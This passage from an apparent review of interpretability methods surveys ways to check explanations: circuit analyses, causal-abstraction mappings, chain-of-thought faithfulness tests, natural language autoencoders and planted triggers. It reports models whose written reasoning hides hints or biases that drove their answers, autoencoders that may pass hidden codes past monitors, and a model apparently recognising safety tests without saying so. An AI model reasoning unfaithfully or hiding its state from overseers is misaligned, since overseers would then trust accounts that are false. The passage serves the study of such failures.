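Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so a test for illusions may reject good explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network gives this reply some support because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, the "illusory" direction takes the place of h₃ when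 the hidden layer is described with rotated axes. But Makelov and colleagues argue that a similar redescription of a real model would have to mix activity from different components, and they think it unlikely that nearly every layer between two communicating components contains a hidden copy of the signal.

### Many explanations of one logic gate

Even if every intervention worked through a pathway the model uses, several explanations might pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines this in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Its main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to identify the steps the network takes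 and the neurons that carry them out.

The difficulty can arise with a single neuron. Suppose, for illustration, that one neuron adds the two inputs:

| A | B | Neuron's activity | Counted as 1 if above 0.5 | Counted as 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "A or B" with the lower cutoff and "A and B" with the higher one. Both descriptions fit its activity perfectly, but a researcher who has to choose between them may explain the next layer differently depending on the choice.

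Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They then used two common strategies for explaining it:

1. They looked for circuits first. They listed every subset of the network and ran each as if it were a complete network. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations, in which every neuron stood for a logic gate that matched its activity.
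2. They started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They then patched these neurons and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 mappings that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The two strategies produced more than 45,000 explanations of one small network, most of them incompatible with each other. The 159 mappings are more troubling for intervention as a standard because they passed a patching test, whereas the far more numerous interpretations of circuits only had to match recorded activity.

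Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, possibly because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline stopped at about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

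These were still toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller in language models but think that anyone who expects this should show why. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, since many explanations are equally simple or differ by a single neuron. They suggest stricter tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's activity and include a justification for every component left out.

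They also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that allows this, and Wu and colleagues had defended distributed alignment search partly on those grounds. But if an auditor has two accounts of a loan model that pass the same tests, and only one includes a step that infers the applicant's sex, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model infers it.

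### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

The second strategy belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. A researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "which name is repeated", and looks for a mapping between that variable and the network's activity. The researcher then changes the variable in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the network then give the same answer. If it is high, researchers usually conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

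How much this shows depends on how flexible the mapping may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that a mapping of unlimited flexibility can perfectly match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof mainly assumes that each layer's activity still identifies the exact input and that every possible output can be produced by some activity in each layer. Roughly, the mapping can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer and insert activity that produces it, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performs.

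Experiments showed that a computer can find such mappings in practice. On the task with two names, flexible mappings reached 100 per cent accuracy in untrained language models with random weights. One Pythia model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping was almost perfectly accurate from the start of training.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate or stretch the activity but not bend it. In the same Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot formally justify the restriction. Some models may also store information in ways that a linear mapping would miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks that do so but reports no known case in a pretrained large language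 model.

Another safeguard is to test the mapping on different material. When the researchers trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low because it had learned about particular names rather than a general step in the model.

A year later, a related team found that linear mappings can also mislead (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026, *Parasite Features*). The team proposed an absurd rule of English grammar in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so "the man is" but "the woman are". A Pythia model does not follow this rule, but it has one direction in its activity that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear mapping can join the two. Patching the joined direction from a sentence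 about a woman into one about a man makes a plural verb more likely, as if the model used the rule. The team calls such a combination a parasite feature.

Unlike that rule, their other main example is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with about 99 per cent accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it carries the one, although Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add without carrying. In 27 + 64 = 91, the last digits add up to 11, so there is a one to carry. If the hypothesis is right, patching in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should lower the answer to 81. The team found a linear mapping that often produced this kind of change. But when they deleted the two dimensions of activity that the mapping used, accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed those dimensions to add. They could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which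 makes it even less likely that they had found the model's own carrying step.

The deletion test is not decisive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The team therefore also examined how the activity was arranged. With a genuine feature, such as the link between plural subjects and plural verbs, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region of activity that produces plural verbs. With the two parasite features, the difference between the inputs was perpendicular to the difference that controlled the output, and the patch moved the activity from one direction to the other.

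The paper treats the pathways that Makelov and colleagues found as a special case of parasite features. A parasite feature requires only two directions that the model does not use together, and no part of it has to be disconnected from the output. Deciding whether the model uses two directions together takes judgement, and the paper defines this independence only informally. It concludes that a faithful feature must pass the patching test but that passing is not enough to show the feature is faithful, even with linear mappings. A researcher can strengthen the case by deleting the feature as well as patching it, and by testing both effects on new kinds of input.

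### Grading automated agents against published circuits

Experiments like these take researchers a long time, so several groups are trying to automate them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it a task, 20 example prompts and the components of a known circuit, but didn't tell it what the components did. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses and ran experiments, including activation patching on sentences it wrote itself. It revised its hypotheses until it settled on a description. Claude then grouped components with similar functions.

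The researchers compared the results with published human analyses of six circuits:

- two circuits for the task with two names, in different models
- one for choosing a number greater than another
- one for completing acronyms
- one for identifying the colour of an object
- one for tracking which object is in which box

As the judge, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one. For comparison, Claude also wrote descriptions in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results, without choosing any experiments.

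Both systems agreed with the human analyses fairly often but not consistently. The agent made 6,382 requests to its experimental tools but performed no better overall than the single pass. The judge always had to choose one of the published descriptions, so some agreement was easy to achieve. In one task with only two groups of components, a judge choosing at random would be right about half the time.

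Haklay and colleagues found that agreement with the published analyses was a poor measure of correctness, partly because the human analyses may be wrong or incomplete. An earlier paper had described one attention head in a Pythia model as a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. The researchers then checked 150 passages from a large text collection, and the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of them. The agent would still have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label, though the label might suit the narrow task in the original paper.

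Memorisation is another problem. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit for the two names without giving it any data, it listed individual heads and their published functions. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the analysis. A reader could easily have missed Claude's memorisation, because Claude did not mention recognising the task during the experiments and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. For the task with objects in boxes, Claude could guess something close to the published explanation without running an experiment.

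The researchers tested how far Claude relied on memory by mixing the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Agreement with the published analysis hardly changed until more than 70 per cent of the mixture was noise, and then fell sharply. If Claude had only been reciting from memory, the noise would have made little difference at any level. The steady agreement under moderate noise is harder to interpret, because Claude may have used its memory or recognised the real pattern despite the noise.

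The comparison also leaves out how a system reached its answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-tested conclusion if both match the same published description. For example, the agent checked whether a head that responded to one person giving something to another also responded to a company sending a proposal to a client. This is a sensible way to test how general a description is, but it did not count toward the score.

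### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose another test that needs neither human explanations nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, and separately the weights that determine what it copies. They defined the distance between the heads as the average change that the two swaps made to the model's next-word predictions.

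They then checked whether heads in the same group were closer to each other than to heads in other groups, using a standard measure called the silhouette score. For each head, let a be its average distance from the rest of its group and b its average distance from the nearest other group:

score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

The average over all heads is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and negative when many heads are closer to another group than to their own. The researchers report results for five of the six circuits.

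| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Single pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Two names, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored well above random ones, which suggests the human researchers had found something real about how the heads work. The automated systems also beat random grouping on average but varied considerably between runs. In four of the five circuits, groupings that scored higher on the swap test also tended to agree more with the published ones. In the fifth, the Pythia circuit with the doubtful "previous-token" head, score and agreement were almost unrelated.

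Even the published groups scored no higher than 0.21, so by this measure they overlap considerably. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept. It can help researchers choose between runs of an automated system without relying on published answers that the system may have memorised. But it evaluates only the grouping, not the descriptions, so a system that sorted every head correctly would get the same score even if its explanation of every group were wrong.

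## Can explanations written in words by a language model be checked?

Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Lindsey and colleagues knew this description was false because they had traced the calculation inside the model. Most people who read a model's account of its own reasoning cannot do that, but they can change the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the account mentions what they changed.

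### Planting a hint

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe the usual test of whether this text is faithful:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, choosing B, for example.
2. Researchers add a hint that favours a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". In other versions, they put the answer in the question's metadata or mark it with black squares.
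3. If the model now chooses D, another language model checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If it does not, the chain counts as unfaithful.

The researchers inserted the hint themselves, so they know one thing that influenced the answer. When Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought failed in every combination of model, dataset and hint. Two larger models also failed often, though on one dataset the failure rate was as low as 65 per cent.

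### Comparing effects with mentions

A planted hint tests a single, artificial influence. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures the influence of everything already in the question. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. The model chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time, and none of the explanations mentioned gender.

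Their method gives each concept in a question, such as the applicants' gender, two scores. The causal effect is the change in the model's answers when the concept changes:

effect = average over the changed versions of Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)]

Here P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the change. The effect is zero if the probabilities stay the same. For the gender swap, it is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. The explanation-implied effect is how often the model's explanations present the concept as an influence, which was zero for gender. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two effects across all the question's concepts.

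GPT-4o listed the concepts, edited the questions and judged what each explanation implied. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which was "generally incompetent". These were the scores for GPT-4o's own answers:

| Concept | Causal effect | Explanation-implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
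| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, though his actions were just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model decline such questions when they mention social identity. The correlation in the table is −0.5, but the published score is −0.34 because it was calculated with a statistical model that also uses the other questions to make the estimate more stable.

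They scored three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90 per cent credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on social bias, yet its explanations concealed biased choices more often than GPT-4o's did. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), while her vital signs had an effect of 0.07. Claude always mentioned the vital signs and never her mental state. Clinicians who rated these explanations for medical accuracy could not have discovered this mismatch by reading them.

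The score is a correlation, so it ignores scale. A model would score a perfect 1 if it mentioned its only real influence in one explanation out of ten and never mentioned anything else. Matton and colleagues also report that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. If two details point to the same diagnosis, removing only one may not change the model's answer, as with "brilliant" and "moving" in the film review.

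### When the tests disagree

Zaman and Srivastava ran two other tests on the chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes, since the answer must have depended on the text. The other trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and counts the chain as faithful if forgetting at least one step changes the answer the model gives without writing a chain.

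In the test with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the failed chains passed in many settings, and 60 per cent passed in one. In the test with forgetting, at least half of one Llama model's testable chains passed on every dataset and hint. A Gemma model showed the opposite pattern, doing better with the dots and worse with forgetting. Which of the two models a developer ranks higher could therefore depend on the test.

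Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A short text has to leave out most of a model's computation, and the hint may be among the things left out. To examine this, they sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor hint, Gemma's figure was close to 0.9 with 16 chains. The two small Llama models stayed below 0.5, and for all three small models extra samples hardly helped with the metadata or black squares hints.

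The score of 0.9 shows that Gemma can mention the hint, but not that any single explanation is likely to mention it. Faithful@16 is about 0.90 even when only 16 of 128 chains, or one in eight, mention the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. To measure the hint's direct effect, they added it to the question but kept the chain written without it. To measure its effect through the chain, they removed the hint but kept the chain the model had written after seeing it. Even when that chain never mentioned the hint, it usually raised the probability of the hinted answer. The chain therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards. But an auditor would still object to a chain that argues for D without revealing that a professor's opinion prompted the argument, because it omits where the argument came from even though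 it accurately shows how the argument led to the answer.

The language model that checked for mentions of the hint was unreliable, with precision of 36 per cent and recall of 31 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two tests using only chains of thought that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

In her 2026 thesis, Sun tests faithfulness metrics with a framework called FaithMATE. She finds that metrics for chains of thought measure different aspects of faithfulness. Training a model to do better on one metric may not improve its score on another. A claim that a model's reasoning is "faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which metric was used.

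### Putting internal activity into words

Researchers can also get a description in words without asking the model to explain itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives the activity from one layer at one token and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activity. Training reduces the average squared error:

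L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activity, z is the text, and R(z) is the reconstruction. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activity. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

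This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to the style of those summaries. The text is readable because of Claude's guesses and the penalty, so its readability is not evidence that the method has found the model's own thoughts.

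### The developers' warnings and checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe their method more cautiously in the paper than Anthropic does in the subtitle of its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text* (2026). They warn that the explanations often contain false details, such as the name of a Korean chronicle that was not in the original text, and that the verbaliser, being a full language model, may infer things that are not in the activity. They recommend reading the explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and using other methods to confirm anything important.

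The researchers followed this advice in their own case studies. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the explanations kept referring to Russian well before the reply began. This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

They also tested the explanations in more general ways:

- Paraphrasing the text, translating it into French or reordering its points lowered the FVE only slightly, so the two copies were probably not communicating through a code hidden in the exact wording.
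- Deleting true claims about the input damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.
- To study whether Opus 4.6 recognises safety tests without saying so, they compared explanations for tests and for ordinary use. References to being tested were more common during tests. They increased or decreased as expected when the team adjusted the model's activity, and tended to fall when the prompts were more realistic.

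No one can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the last check is indirect. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but point out that a state responding only to artificial-looking prompts would pass the same checks. The word "belief" comes from the verbaliser's description, which none of the checks tests.

### Enough to identify, not enough to describe

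Their main objection is that an explanation can get a high reconstruction score by identifying a state, whether or not it correctly describes what the state does. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the second gives the state's purpose, which is to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to work out which activity to rebuild. If so, deleting the second part would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

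Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related result. Suppose that a verbaliser swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. For any such swap σ, the combined effect is

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where V is the verbaliser. The reconstruction is exactly the same as before, so the score is too, but a person would read "mouse" wherever the text should have said "rabbit". No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. The proof does not show that trained autoencoders behave this way.

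### From rabbit to mouse

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments seems to answer the objection. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activity, and added the difference to the model's real activity at the line break:

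h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

When the strength α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activity entirely with the reconstruction from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an autoencoder trained at a different layer.

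The experiment shows that the words in an explanation can matter to the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this but argue that it doesn't validate the reconstruction score (FVE). The word "mouse" directed the reconstructor to a different region of activity, but researchers learned what that region does only by intervening on the model and reading its output. They are right on this point, since the score played no part in the result.

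The intervention is also weaker evidence of planning than it appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that adding activity associated with "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whatever the original activity was doing. They also changed every reference to the rhyme at once, so the result can't show which of the explanation's claims was correct.

In another of their experiments, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, which produced more odd numbers than steering with a random direction did. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it did not simply promote a word, and the result is better evidence that the activity influences the choice. It still does not establish that the activity is a belief about rewards,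 because the model might respond to the added activity as it would to a new instruction. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld propose making this kind of test routine. A researcher would edit one claim about what a state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

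### False text that reconstructs well

In practice, too, false explanations can support reconstruction about as well as more accurate ones. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from Claude's ordinary guesses and the second from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final FVEs were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68. Another Claude model judged that 7.6 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims fitted the text, compared with 0.7 per cent of the second's. Training on reconstruction had lowered the first autoencoder's figure from 21 per cent.

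Both versions usually named the text's final token correctly, which may account for much of their success. An autoencoder trained only on the part of Claude's guesses about that token reached an FVE of 0.67.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims written by a released Qwen autoencoder and changed them one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test misses some real dependence, but the score evidently depended mostly on the general subject. In small artificial models whose contents Dingeto knew exactly, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false words. A reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser was mostly unaffected by those words but still responded to the true claims. Fraser-Taliente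 and colleagues' paraphrasing test might miss such a code, because a paraphrase can keep the same false word.

Findings differ on how further training affects false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026).

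They also show that the score can fail to reward true information. Suppose the activity is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The text "left or right", when correct, rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four. So the reconstructor's best possible score is no better than without the text.

### What a reader can still learn

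Explanations can be useful for prediction even when the original text does not support most of their claims. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, Lek and colleagues found that the text contradicted or did not support more than 75 per cent of the claims in the explanations. Yet a language model that read only the explanations could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

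Denamganaï tested which distinctions survive in the text. A language model wrote a true statement about a conversation and several false versions that changed one or two details. Another then tried to pick out the true one. Its gain is the share of the distance between its score with unrelated evidence and a perfect score:

gain = (score − score with unrelated evidence) / (1 − score with unrelated evidence)

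The explanations gave a gain of 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, while the conversation itself gave between 92 and 100 per cent. The explanations were much better for identifying which conversation a statement came from, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen. We would expect this pattern if Šekrst and Geld are right, although both models are small and explanations for larger ones may be more accurate.

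Explanations of internal activity would be most valuable for facts that the conversation does not reveal, since anyone with the conversation can check statements about it. Denamganaï therefore also planted hints in multiple-choice questions, then reran each question without the hint to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activity, could detect when the hint had caused the answer, but the autoencoders' explanations of the same activity never mentioned the hint.

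## What happens when the right explanation is known in advance?

Researchers who plant a hint in a question know one thing that influenced the model's answer. They can also decide in advance what a whole model will rely on, by planting a pattern in the training data or building a network around a chosen algorithm. After confirming that the finished model uses the pattern or algorithm, they test whether an explanation method finds it. This provides the ground truth that ordinary models lack, so an explanation cannot score well just by looking sensible.

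### Triggers planted in photographs

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve faults in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each fault makes the network give a wrong answer when a particular trigger appears. Four of the triggers were small stickers, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8 per cent of the time. Another four were textures applied to the whole picture, and the last four were ordinary objects. One of these objects, a fork, made the network answer "cicada" 30.8 per cent of the time.

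The team tested 16 attribution methods on pictures with stickers, measuring how closely each heat map correlated with the sticker's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only Occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

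This test was easier than real fault-finding, because the researchers supplied pictures that already contained the trigger. But a faithful heat map could still score poorly. If the network responded only to the smiley's mouth, the map would highlight only the mouth and correlate poorly with the whole sticker.

Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that need no such pictures, because they generate an image designed to make the network give a chosen answer. A thousand people looked at these images and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. Guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time, and people averaged no more than 50 per cent with any single method. None of the methods worked for the textures. People who saw the images from all nine methods together did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

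### False signals in medical images

An engineer looking for a shortcut usually doesn't know what it is. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined how much this matters. In one experiment, a network sorted X-rays of children's hands by stage of bone development, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They also tried stripes and a blurred background as the false signal, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

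They checked that the planting had worked by adding the signal to new images. A network counted as relying on the signal if this switched its answer to the planted class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time. They then compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and they regard 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

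| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores the tag | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network ignored it. In the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag better for the network that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the network's dependence on the blurred background.

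Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged images. On untagged hand X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps for the faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75, while the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would have revealed the fault. The maps from the other three methods did differ between the two networks, but an engineer usually has no normal network to compare against, and a difference on untagged images would not suggest a tag.

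They also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5, and warned some of them that it might rely on a false signal. People who saw no explanations gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Those who saw explanations but had no warning gave it a 3, so the explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. The only group to give it a 2 had received the warning and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a user-named concept, such as "tag", affects the classifier's answer.

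*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reports a more favourable result. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0 and 100 per cent of the positive training images. The test images contained the same signal in the same proportion. The more images they altered, the better the classifiers scored, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the classifiers were relying on the added signal.

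The team scored each heat map by counting how many of the signal's pixels were among the tenth of the picture that the map marked most strongly. The best of the six methods were SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Attri-Net, a classifier that bases its predictions on its own heat maps. SHAP detected the tag extremely well but the lines poorly. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the signal. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the team scored only X-rays on which adding the signal changed the diagnosis. Even a network trained on clean images had responded to the signal in those X-rays, so a faithful map should have highlighted it.

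Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably expose a false signal, but they tested this only on images that contained the signal, using a program that had been given its location. Adebayo and colleagues also had some success under those conditions, and their most negative findings concern people who did not know what to look for. Their study did not include SHAP or Attri-Net, so it is unknown whether either method would alert such people to a false signal.

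### Artificial data with known features

Nobody knows which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) should find in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activity from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and each sample was the sum of about 20 features in varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these samples, giving each the correct number of units and the correct number to use at once.

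In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four SAE designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. They mainly found the most common features. With the frequencies the researchers chose, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activations, so an SAE can reproduce much of the data while missing nearly all the other features.

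Unequal frequencies only partly explain the poor recovery. When every feature was equally common, the same three designs reproduced about 67 per cent of the variation but recovered almost nothing. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, so the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because it strictly limits how many units can be active in each sample, which leaves less room for other ways of reproducing the data.

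The ranking of SAE designs depends on how researchers make the data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features, some correlated and many arranged in hierarchies, like a "golden retriever" feature that can be active only when "dog" is. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best of the designs tested, though imperfectly, despite poor reconstruction. They learn general features before specific ones, which may suit hierarchical data. Tests on real language models show the same combination of good features and poor reconstruction, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite this and several similar matches as evidence that their results apply to real models.

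Known features can also show whether the scores used on real models are reliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the artificial data and checked whether standard scores rose with the SAEs' true quality. One score, meant to measure how well removing certain units corrects a biased classifier, was negatively correlated with true quality at some settings. On a real language model, this score and a related one could get worse as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. Chanin advises against using either. The experiment could not test automated scores for labels, because the artificial features have no meaning that a label could describe.

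### Networks built around a known circuit

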